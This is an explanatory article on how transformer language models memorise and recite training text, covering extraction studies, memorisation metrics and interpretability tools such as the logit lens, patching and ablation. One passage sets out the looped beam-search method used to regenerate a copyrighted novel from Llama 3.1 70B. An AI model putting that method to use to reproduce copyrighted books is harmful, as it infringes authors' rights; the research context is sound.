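# Where a transformer forms and expresses its recall of memorised text

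## Memorised text and how a transformer produces it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the true next token more probable across a very large collection of text. The network mostly learns general things such as grammar, common facts and the conventions of a genre, but it can also reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of similar layers, so it makes sense to ask where in the stack the model recalls a memorised passage.

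The clearest cases come from books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, the opening sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, told them to continue it verbatim, and then kept asking for more. In these tests, run in August and September 2025, Gemini produced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word and Grok 70.3%, without any trick to get round safeguards. Only matching blocks of at least 100 words counted, and Gemini's longest was 9,070 words, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*. As a control, the researchers used a novel published after the models' training had ended, and neither model could continue its opening. Recitation on this scale is unusual, as most of the experiments in the study recovered 10% of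 a book or less.

### Measuring recall

Because a whole book is too long to test conveniently, researchers cut training text into short sequences and split each one into a prefix, which they give the model, and a continuation, which the model has to produce. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) supplied the usual definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token prefix *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when given *p* under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

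The standard test of memorisation uses a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the minimum for a sound claim of extraction. Several studies of model internals use 32 tokens for each.

How much memorised text a model reproduces depends heavily on the prefix. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-2 completed "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but the prompt "pi is 3.14159" produced 799. Carlini and colleagues found the same effect on a large test set weighted towards text that recurs in the training data. With its weights unchanged, a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of continuations after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

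A yes-or-no test also throws away the near misses. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, used a graded measure, the memorisation score, which is the share of continuation tokens that the model gets right in the right position:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_k = y_k]$$

Here $x_k$ is the token the model generates at position $k$, $y_k$ is the true one, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With a continuation of 32 tokens, 24 matches give 24/32 = 0.75. A score of 1 means full memorisation, and a score of 0 puts the sequence in the unmemorised group. A model that skips one token near the start and then recites the rest perfectly will score close to zero, because every later token is one position too early.

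An exact match does not prove recall. In Cooper's crudest example, a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will print it whether or not the sentence was in its training data. A model can also complete predictable text it never saw in training, which is harder to notice. Carlini and colleagues took passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection, and gave the prefixes to two models of similar size. GPT-Neo 1.3B, trained on the Pile, completed 40% of the passages exactly. A GPT-2 model, trained on other web text, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

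Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how the length of the continuation affects apparent recall. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent recall can be explained without memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that overlapped with the training data. A 32-token continuation falls between those lengths, so a set of "memorised" 32-token sequences probably includes some that the model predicted from the prefix without having memorised them.

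The test can also miss memorised text. Models store some text in their weights that no ordinary prompt makes them produce, so the "unmemorised" sequences that many experiments use as controls may include stored ones.

### From prefix to continuation

Take the prefix "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet", whose next word in the book is "Drive", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. Inside GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers, the token "Privet" starts as an integer, its place in a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. The model uses that integer to look up a row in a table, the embedding matrix, and the row is a vector of 1,024 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. (Newer models such as Pythia and OLMo bring position in during attention.)

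The resulting vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and each block computes a vector and adds it to the stream. Leaving out the normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$a_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = a_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(a_\ell)$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Details differ between model families; in Pythia, for example, the attention and MLP blocks in a layer take the same input. Because every block only adds to the hidden state, the final state in GPT-2 medium is the starting vector plus 48 contributions, 24 from attention and 24 from MLPs. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one contribution and measure the effect.

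Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several parallel heads. At the position of "Privet", each head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including this one. The head converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, then adds up value vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. This lets information about "Dursley" and "number four" reach the stream at "Privet". The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the stream at each position separately.

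After layer 24, the output layer multiplies the normalised final state by the unembedding matrix to produce a raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If recall works, "Drive" has the highest probability.

The model has to process the whole prefix before it can produce that first word. The prediction comes from the stream at the last prefix position, and the attention heads there need the hidden states of all the earlier positions at the layer below. Since every prefix token is already known, the model can compute them all in parallel, in a single forward pass. The continuation allows no such shortcut. "Drive" does not exist as an input until the model has chosen it, and the word after "Drive" depends on it. So the chosen token goes back in at the bottom, gets its own embedding and its own residual stream, and climbs through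 all 24 layers before the next choice. Formally, the probability of a continuation $y$ after a prefix $p$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this loop to generate an entire novel in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They started Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it generate 50 tokens at a time, appending each batch to the input and dropping the oldest tokens once the input reached 3,000. Instead of greedy decoding, they used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (here eight) and selects the most probable. The model tended to predict the end of the text at the end of each chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading there. Once the opening words had dropped out, the input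 contained only the model's own output and those headings. The generated text still matched the 304-page book with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that, for this model and this book, the true next token has by far the highest probability throughout, which helps explain why the loop keeps reproducing the text for so long. With a less firmly memorised text, a wrong token enters the input and changes what every later prediction is based on.

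The loop limits how information can move between layers, which matters for any claim about them. Attention in layer 5 draws only on hidden states that have come up through layer 4, at this position and earlier ones. Whatever the top layers compute at "Privet" can therefore reach the lower layers at the next position only through the chosen token.

### Three things called encoding

Papers on memorisation use "encoding" in at least three different senses, and a claim such as "the passage is encoded early" means something different in each.

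Ahmed and colleagues describe training data as encoded in a model's weights. This is storing, a change that training makes once and that remains whether or not anyone supplies the prefix. When a user supplies the prefix, the model uses every layer to turn it into hidden states, and "encoding" is most useful as a term for this temporary representation. Some writers call the lower layers' work "encoding" and the upper layers' work "decoding", but a decoder-only transformer isn't divided into two such halves.

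The last usage fits badly, as a count of layer computations shows. For a 32-token prefix, GPT-2 medium runs 24 layers at 32 positions, or 768 layer computations. That pass produces the first token of a 32-token continuation, and the other 31 tokens need 31 × 24 = 744 more computations, so the lower layers do almost as much work after the prompt ends as before.

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) experimentally separate storing a string from representing its prefix. They trained small transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, which have no grammar to exploit, so correct prediction has to come from memory. Halfway through training they switched to fresh strings, and the models forgot the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues then took a finished one-layer model and restored only its MLP weights from before the switch, keeping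 the new attention weights. Accuracy on the forgotten strings rose above chance, so the old MLP weights still held something specific to those strings.

A simple classifier given the attention output could identify, with over 80% accuracy, which of 1,000 unfamiliar strings the model was processing. Given the MLP output, its accuracy stayed well below 50%. When the researchers held attention weights at zero throughout training, models failed to learn the strings at all. In this setting, attention represents which sequence is present, and the MLP stores what comes next. These results come from a one-layer network and random bits, so they don't show how that division would spread over 24 or 36 layers, or whether it holds for prose.

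### Formation and expression

Locating recall in a transformer means locating two computations. Formation of recall is the computation that ranks the memorised token above every other token in the vocabulary. Expression of recall is the computation that turns this lead into a high output probability. The memorised token can rank first and still have a low output probability.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 at some layer, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a later layer multiplies the logits by four, to 8, 4 and 0, the probabilities become about 98%, 2% and nearly zero, but the order stays the same. The later layer expressed a choice that was already there. A plot of probability against depth would rise sharply at that layer, which could easily suggest that the memory came from it.

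The distinction also affects what the standard test measures. Greedy decoding only needs each memorised token to be the most probable one at the last layer, even by a small margin. Sampling is far more demanding because the token probabilities multiply. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, so ordinary sampling would produce the whole continuation about 0.5% of the time, while greedy decoding would produce it every time. An extractable sequence is therefore one whose recall has formed by the last layer, though its expression may still be weak.

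Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, hypothesise two such stages, in which lower layers set up the features and routing that exact recall needs and upper layers mainly convert them into output probabilities. The definitions of formation and expression fit other patterns equally well. A token could take the lead only in the last few layers, so that formation and expression nearly coincide. It could also lead at layer 8, fall behind at layer 12 and regain the lead at layer 20, in which case the "layer of formation" depends on whether one counts the first lead or the lasting one.

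### Four tools for looking inside

The logit lens takes the hidden state after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\gamma(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the model's last normalisation step and $W_U$ its unembedding matrix. The result is a full next-token distribution for every layer, which gives both the rank and the probability of the memorised token. This makes the method the natural tool for distinguishing where recall forms from where it is expressed. However, it only observes the layers, so it does not show that later layers use the information it reveals. A token may also be present in a form that the output layer cannot yet decode, so a low rank in a lower layer is weak evidence that the token is absent.

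Activation patching tests which internal values cause a model to recite memorised text. A researcher runs the model once on the intact prefix, so that it recites, and once on a prefix with one word changed, so that it does not. Copying an internal value, such as the hidden state at layer 5 and position 12, from the intact run into the altered one shows whether that value is enough to restore the memorised token. Copying in the other direction shows whether recitation depends on that value. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where internal values affect recitation.

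Such a map covers only what differs between the two runs, and changing a different word may produce a different map. It also traces information as it moves through the model, so a hidden state at layer 5 that restores the recitation may only be carrying something that weights in layer 2 put there, or a cue that weights in layer 9 depend on.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much the model's output worsens. Some researchers set the contribution to zero, and others replace it with an average over many inputs. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison, replaced each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. If recitation collapses, the model needed the component, but possibly for all text and not just for recitation. Setting a value to zero can also push the residual stream into a state that never occurred in training, which may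 make the model fail on ordinary text as well. A good ablation study therefore tests ordinary text too. If recitation survives, the component may still contribute to it, since other heads can supply the same information. Because generated tokens return as input, a single early error after an ablation can ruin the rest of the continuation and make a modest effect look like a complete loss of recall.

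Gradient attribution takes less compute, because one backward pass gives the derivative of an output, such as the log-probability of the memorised token, with respect to every activation or weight in the model. A large derivative means that a small change there would shift the output a lot. It doesn't show that the passage is stored there, because a component that every signal has to pass through can have a large gradient without storing any of the passage.

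It is just as easy to overlook weights that do store a passage. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At $p = 0.6$ that is 0.4, and at $p = 0.999$ it is 0.001. Backpropagation carries these factors into every gradient further down the network, so when the model recites a passage with near certainty, the weights that store it can have very small gradients.

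### The models

None of these tools works on Gemini or Grok, because patching and ablation need the weights and outsiders can only send and receive text. Research on memorisation also needs the training data, to establish that a passage was in it, and Chen and colleagues note that the developers of well-known open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek do not release theirs. Most of the evidence on where recall happens therefore comes from a few smaller and mostly older models.

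| Model | Parameters | Layers | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 24 | WebText |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | WebText |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 125M | 12 | The Pile |
| Pythia | 70M / 160M / 410M / 1B / 1.4B / 2.8B / 6.9B / 12B | 6 / 12 / 24 / 16 / 24 / 32 / 32 / 36 | The Pile |
| OLMo 1 | 1B / 7B | 16 / 32 | Dolma |
| OLMo 2 | 1B / 7B / 13B / 32B | 16 / 32 / 40 / 64 | OLMo-Mix and Dolmino |
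| OLMo 3 | 7B / 32B | 32 / 64 | Dolma 3 |

GPT-2 is the only one of these models whose training data was never published. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of web pages, so anyone who studies recall in GPT-2 has to choose text that was almost certainly in WebText. EleutherAI, the research group that compiled the Pile, trained GPT-Neo and Pythia. It also trained a second set of Pythia models on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed.

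The results need to be read with each model's layer count in mind, because layer 12 is the top of GPT-Neo 125M, the middle of GPT-2 medium and a third of the way up GPT-2 large. Model size is also a poor guide to depth, since Pythia 1B has 16 layers, eight fewer than Pythia 410M.

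## Pythia: what changes where the prompt ends

The Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order and differ mainly in size, so they suit comparisons between memorised and unmemorised text. Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two in seven of these models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model with 32 tokens of training text and looked at what happened before and after the end of the prompt. They used the versions trained on the deduplicated Pile to limit the effect of repeated documents.

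### What the input can reveal

Before the first layer, a memorised sequence differs from an unmemorised one only in which tokens it contains and in what order. The embedding matrix gives "Drive" the same vector in *Harry Potter* as in a parking notice, and in Pythia, shuffling the prefix only changes the order of the vectors.

Training on a passage adjusts the embedding rows for its tokens, but so does training on any other text that contains those tokens. The input contains everything the model needs to identify the passage, but the model must combine tokens to do so, and it can't combine them before the first attention block. Anything a researcher measures before that point is a property of the text, such as how common its words are.

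### Token frequency at the boundary

Chen and colleagues measured exactly that. They counted how often each token occurs in the training data and averaged the counts at each position, separately for sequences with different memorisation scores. The continuations in this analysis were 16 tokens long, so a half-memorised sequence has eight matching tokens and a quarter-memorised one has four. For the 1B model the averages around the boundary, in billions of occurrences, were:

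| Matching tokens | Last prefix token | 1st continuation token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.67 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 8 of 16 | 1.56 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 4 of 16 | 1.48 | 1.99 | 2.30 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 1.70 |
| 0 of 16 | 1.97 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.64 | 1.67 |

In fully memorised sequences, the average count rises by 0.10 billion from the last prefix token to the first continuation token. In unmemorised sequences it falls by 0.98 billion, then recovers over the next few positions. Chen and colleagues call the rise a positive boundary effect and the fall a negative one. They conclude that frequent first tokens make the rest of a sequence easier to memorise, and that infrequent ones make it easier to forget.

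The fall does not necessarily mean that the first continuation token is a rare word, because a few very common tokens, such as commas and "the", dominate an average of raw counts. If one position in ten holds a token with 10 billion occurrences and the other nine hold tokens with 100 million, the average is 1.09 billion. Without the very common token, the average drops to 100 million, even though no rare word has appeared. The study describes these as counts for the "generated token", so it is unclear whether they refer to the model's output or to the true text. The two are identical in fully memorised sequences but differ at every position of the continuation in unmemorised ones.

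From the 70M to the 12B model, the rise for memorised text shrinks from 0.115 to 0.039 billion, while the fall for unmemorised text grows from 0.90 to 1.02 billion. The 0.039 billion rise is too small to mean much, because the 12B model's averages change by as much as 0.11 billion between neighbouring positions inside the prefix.

### Entropy moves the other way

On the output side, Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over 10,000 sequences. Entropy is a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

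$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $v$. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit, while one at 99% and another at 1% give about 0.08 bits.

At the first continuation token, entropy jumps for unmemorised sequences and drops for memorised and half-memorised ones. The drop is smaller for fully memorised sequences, whose entropy is already low inside the prefix. Larger models have lower entropy overall and a smaller drop for memorised text, but their jump for unmemorised text is about the same.

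The entropy of the final distribution measures expression, so it does not show which layer recall formed in. It also does not depend on which token is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong also has low entropy.

### Why the break falls at the end of the prompt

For fully memorised sequences, the model performs the same computation at token 33 whether it wrote that token itself or read it in the prompt. Its output is identical to the training text, so the tokens fed back in are the ones it would have received if the researchers had supplied the whole passage. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so the hidden states are the same too. The curves therefore can't show a change inside the model, such as a switch into a recall mode, when the prompt ends.

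For unmemorised sequences, the model computes its first prediction from the true prefix alone. Its input differs from the original text one step later, after it has chosen a wrong token. The jump in entropy at the first continuation token therefore comes before the model's own errors can have any effect.

The way the researchers sorted the sequences does change at the boundary, because the memorisation score depends only on the continuation and not on whether the model could predict the tokens inside the prefix. The model must miss the first continuation token to score zero and get it right to score one.

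Sorting sequences by whether the model predicts the first continuation token correctly can produce a sharp break in the plot where the prompt ends, even if the model has memorised nothing. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all positions in a text are easy to predict and half are hard. At easy positions, the next token has an average count of 2.4 billion and the model is right 90% of the time. At hard positions, the average count is 1.0 billion and the model is right 10% of the time. Inside the prefix, the average count is 1.7 billion for both groups of sequences. At the first continuation token, 90% of the sequences the model gets wrong have a hard position, so their average falls to 1.14 billion. Of the sequences it gets right, 90% have an easy position, so their average rises to 2.26 billion.

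The real data show several signs of this. In unmemorised sequences, the last prefix token is unusually common, with a frequency of 1.97 billion against an average of 1.75 billion for the whole prefix, as expected if many failures come after words like "the", which many different words can follow. In the quarter-memorised group, average frequency peaks at 2.59 billion at the fourth continuation token, just before the matches typically end. In the half-memorised group it peaks at the eighth token, apparently for the same reason. In fully memorised sequences, the last prefix token is less common than the tokens before it, as with "Privet", which leaves little doubt that "Drive" comes next.

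The quarter-memorised sequences start with more frequent tokens than the fully memorised ones, which is also a problem for the idea that frequent first tokens drive memorisation. Their first four tokens look much like the successes in the made-up case, where the model does well because the tokens are common, but the model then goes wrong. Tokens in the fully memorised continuations have an average frequency of 1.74 billion, close to the 1.71 billion of their own prefixes. A model can recall a stored passage whether or not the next token is common, so this flat curve may be better evidence of memory than the small rise at the boundary.

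Token frequency may still affect memorisation. In their 2026 comparison of twenty models, Chen and colleagues again found that unmemorised text tends to have lower token frequencies, though the distributions overlap. Yet rare tokens may help recall by identifying the passage. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes earlier work that found a memorisation-related attention head in GPT-Neo 125M that focuses on rare tokens. Averaging frequency over the prefix and continuation would hide the difference between a rare token the model receives as a cue and one it must produce at the start of the continuation.

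Separating failure to predict from absence of memory would require comparing sequences whose first continuation tokens are equally hard to predict without memory. A second model that never saw the passages could estimate that difficulty. The Pythia comparison has no such model, because the models of every size were trained on the same text.

### Clusters in the last layer

Chen and colleagues also compared the hidden states of sequences with different memorisation scores. For each generated token, they took the state after the last layer and measured Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Sequences with similar scores lay close together. Fully memorised sequences and those with high but imperfect scores had cosine similarities above 0.9. The distances shrank as generation went on, while the angles stayed fairly stable.

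The study calls these vectors embeddings, but they come from the end of processing, not from the lookup table at the input. The clusters would look the same whether the groups had separated in layer 2 or in the final layer, so they can't help locate where recall forms.

Some clustering is almost inevitable this close to the output. Only one normalisation and one matrix multiplication separate the hidden state from the next-token distribution, which the entropy results show is sharper for memorised text. States that lead to confident predictions may resemble each other for that reason alone.

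Chen and colleagues propose that sequences with high but imperfect scores cluster with fully memorised ones because the model is paraphrasing memorised text. The model may be doing this, but the clusters don't show it. A paraphrase has to resemble its own original, whereas the clusters contain different passages with similar scores. A software licence and a Bible verse could lie close together in the last layer without the model's version of the verse being a paraphrase of the real one. A direct test would compare each generated continuation with its true continuation, and then with the true continuations of other passages that have the same score.

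The figure of 0.9 also needs a baseline, because hidden states in transformers tend to lie unexpectedly close together in angle. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023) describes this property, called anisotropy, and reports it even in models trained on data other than text. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) connects it with concentration along a few dominant directions and warns that some conclusions in this literature depend on fragile metrics.

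A shared direction can produce a high similarity by itself. Suppose that every hidden state contains the same component of length 3, plus a component of length 1 that is specific to the text, and that all these components are at right angles to each other. For two unrelated texts the cosine similarity is then:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{3^2}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{3^2+1^2}} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

A similarity of 0.9 could mean a lot or nothing, depending on how similar two randomly chosen sequences are in the same model. The change in similarity across memorisation scores is more informative than the absolute value, though it has the same problem with confidence.

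Comparisons between model sizes are even harder. Chen and colleagues found larger distances and lower cosine similarities in larger models. They attribute this to wider hidden states, which have 512 numbers in the 70M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. If each number varied by the same amount in both models, the extra width alone would double the typical Euclidean distance, even if both processed memorised text in the same way.

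### Predicting which tokens will match

Chen and colleagues trained a separate transformer to label each continuation token as memorised or unmemorised, using last-layer hidden states and statistics such as entropy. For 32-token continuations, it labelled 78.6% of tokens correctly with Pythia 70M as the underlying model and 80.8% with Pythia 12B. It labelled every token correctly in only about 6% of sequences.

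An accuracy of 80% may be weak evidence, because most training text is unmemorised. If four in five tokens in a test set are unmemorised, a classifier that always answers "unmemorised" scores 80% without using the hidden states. The fully correct predictions suggest a bias towards that answer, since they came mostly from sequences with low memorisation scores and, for the 6.9B model, never from highly memorised ones.

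If the classifier's errors were independent, its 80.8% accuracy on each token would make all 32 labels correct for only about 0.1% of sequences, far below the actual 6%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some sequences, while others are easy to label from start to finish. This fits the observation that matching tokens tend to come in runs.

One of the study's examples shows what the classifier may have learned to recognise. The prefix contains a question about the number of minutes between 2:02 AM and 2:01 PM, followed by 7, the first digit of the answer (719). The true continuation completes the answer and repeats the question with the times 5:46 PM and 3:32. Pythia got 11 of the 16 tokens right, a memorisation score of 0.69, and the classifier labelled all 16 correctly. The correct tokens were the rest of the answer, a line break, the words of the repeated question, the colons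 and "and". The five misses were the new hours and minutes and "PM", the only parts the model could not work out from the prefix.

The score counts those 11 tokens as memorised, but "guessed" is a better word for them, because the prefix makes them largely predictable. Recalled tokens are ones the prefix doesn't determine, so the model has to get them from storage. In this example the model recalled almost nothing, even though the score is well above a half.

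### Intrinsic dimension

Token frequency doesn't capture how the words in a text relate to each other. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested a measure that does. Each token's context-dependent vector is a point, and the measure is an estimate of how many independent directions the text's cloud of points occupies. Even in a space of several hundred dimensions, the cloud may lie close to a two-dimensional curved surface.

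The estimator, called TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows a simple law that depends only on the dimension $d$:

$$P(\mu \le x) = 1 - x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

The median ratio is therefore $2^{1/d}$. The second neighbour tends to be clearly further away than the first when $d$ is small, but the two distances become nearly equal as $d$ grows. Arnold reports a dimension of 2.08 for a website privacy notice and 9.07 for a travel description of an African lakeside town, which correspond to median ratios of about 1.40 and 1.08.

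Arnold took 150-token sequences from the Pile, grouped them by how many exact copies the training data contained, and tested four models from the GPT-Neo family with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. Among sequences with fewer than 10 copies, all four models reproduced low-dimensional text more often than high-dimensional. With 10 to 100 copies, the effect was weaker in the large models and slightly reversed in the small ones. Above 100 copies, dimension made almost no difference.

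The vectors came from BERT, not from the GPT-Neo models whose memorisation Arnold measured, so the result concerns the kind of text that models tend to reproduce. It can't show where recall forms in GPT-Neo, or even whether GPT-Neo represents the memorised passages in few dimensions.

Predictability is a rival explanation. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a prompt's intrinsic dimension correlates with how unpredictable its tokens are for the model on average. A privacy notice is easier to continue than a travel description, whether or not the model has stored the notice. Privacy notices also circulate in many slightly different versions, so a notice with three exact copies may have thousands of near-copies. Arnold acknowledges that counting only exact copies leaves these out.

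This matters most for rarely repeated texts, where Arnold's effect was strongest. Kiyomaru and colleagues (2024) found in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* that the standard test produces false positives, and that when it flags an infrequent text as memorised, the cause is typically something other than memorisation.

One possible control is to ask how much the continuation depends on its own prefix. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) divides the probability of a continuation $s$ after its true prefix $p$ by its average probability after other prefixes $q_i$ sampled from the data:

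$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

The ratio is low for a stock phrase that is likely after many prefixes and high for a phone number that is likely only after its owner's name. It is less useful for text that continues a pattern in its own prefix. For example, the repeated question about minutes would also get a high ratio, because it is very likely after the first question and very unlikely after most other text, even though the model could have predicted its wording from the prefix.

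## Idioms in GPT-2 and BERT: rank rises first, probability later

The Pythia comparison read hidden states only after the last layer. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022; final version May 2023) had already looked at every layer, in two sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT. BERT is an older Google model that fills in a masked word and can use the text on both sides of it. Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison of twenty models uses the same kind of layer readout.

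### Text that a model can complete only from memory

Haviv and colleagues wanted test cases they could choose without searching the training data. They split each text into a target, the last word, and a prefix, all the words before it, and set two criteria. The target must be the only correct continuation, whatever the surrounding context. The prefix must also be irreducible, meaning that if any part of it is changed or removed, the target is no longer the only correct continuation.

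"Crying over spilt milk" meets both criteria. A model that relied on meaning alone could continue "crying over spilt" with "wine", "water" or "juice", and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" points to "milk" by itself. "It's raining cats and dogs" has only one correct ending but isn't irreducible, because a model that had never seen the idiom could predict "dogs" from "cats".

The researchers collected English idioms from three datasets and a language-school website, then removed 55.7% of them. Most of those removed had fewer than four words, which often leaves the ending open, since "break a" could continue with "window" or "promise" as well as "leg". They also removed idioms whose target at least three of four language models could predict from a fragment of the prefix, and idioms whose target was too close in meaning to a word in the prefix. This left 814 idioms, averaging 4.7 words,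 including "make a mountain out of a molehill" and "think outside the box".

An idiom counts as memorised if the model correctly predicts the first token of the target. GPT-2 medium memorised 364 of the 814 idioms (44.7%), GPT-2 large 392, BERT base 230 and BERT large 305.

Some of the 364 may still be guesses. GPT-2 medium was one of the four models in the filter, and an idiom stayed in the dataset when just GPT-2 medium and one other model could predict its ending from a fragment. Completing an idiom is also much easier than reproducing 32 or 50 tokens. A popular idiom probably appears many times in the training data in unrelated contexts, so a model may not complete it the same way it recites a page of a novel.

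### Candidate promotion and confidence boosting

Haviv and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer to track the rank and probability of the token that the model eventually output, whether or not it was correct. They averaged both measures over the memorised idioms and, for comparison, over the idioms that the model got wrong and over random Wikipedia prefixes of similar length. Rank starts at 0 for the most probable token, so a falling rank means that the token is moving towards the top of the model's predictions.

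For memorised idioms in GPT-2 medium, the average rank after the first layer was about 6,000, compared with 3,000 for the comparison sets. In GPT-2 large, the figures were about 3,000 and 1,500. The rank then fell to nearly zero while the probability barely changed. Haviv and colleagues call this phase candidate promotion, and it corresponds to the formation of recall. In GPT-2 large, it lasted until layer 20, when the probability was still below 0.1.

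After that the probability climbed steeply, in a phase called confidence boosting, which corresponds to expression. The probability ended above 0.6 for memorised idioms in all four models and around 0.2 for the comparison sets, which showed the two phases only faintly.

The paper concludes from this that models store and retrieve memorised information in the "early layers". The word "early" needs care, because layer 20 is already past the middle of GPT-2 large's 36 layers. The curves are consistent with recall being fully formed well before the output, but not with it forming near the input.

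A token can lead with a very low probability because it competes with the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "milk" has a logit of 4 and each of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a logit of 0. Multiplying all the logits by a factor $s$ gives:

$$p(\text{milk}) = \frac{e^{4s}}{e^{4s} + 50{,}256}$$

The probability of "milk" is 0.1% with $s = 1$, 5.6% with $s = 2$, and 76% with $s = 3$. "Milk" ranks first in all three cases.

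The same formula could make a steady process look like two phases. Suppose each layer adds exactly 1 to the lead of "milk" over the other tokens. Going from a lead of 6 to 8 raises the probability by about 5 percentage points, while going from 10 to 12 raises it by 46. A plot of probability against depth would show a long flat stretch and then a sudden climb, even though every layer added the same amount to the lead. The abrupt rise in the idiom curves is therefore weak evidence that the upper layers do a different job from the lower ones.

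### What the average curves hide

Average rank is a poor guide to when a typical idiom's target reaches rank 0. If 99 targets have rank 0 and one has rank 6,000, the average is 60. Haviv and colleagues sorted GPT-2 medium's memorised idioms into seven clusters, and 55% of the idioms were in a cluster whose targets had a low rank from the start. If those targets contributed almost nothing to the average of 6,000, the remaining 45% must have averaged about 13,000. Fewer than half of the idioms therefore showed candidate promotion over thousands of places, while confidence boosting appeared in every cluster.

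The scale of the plot also affects how the results look. On a linear axis that runs to 6,000, a fall to rank 100 looks like the end of the process, even though 100 tokens still rank above the target. On a logarithmic axis, the gap between memorised and other text looks smaller in the first layers and larger in the upper layers than it does on a linear one.

Haviv and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell whether a model had completed an idiom correctly. They balanced the test sets, so guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy depended heavily on which measurements they gave it:

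| Input to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| Token identities only | 58.0% | 59.4% | 58.8% | 71.6% |

In GPT-2 large, the token's rank across all 36 layers was no more informative than the tokens' identities. The final probability was nearly as informative as the probabilities at every layer. This weakens the case for candidate promotion as a signature of memory, since any token the model outputs has to reach rank 0, memorised or not.

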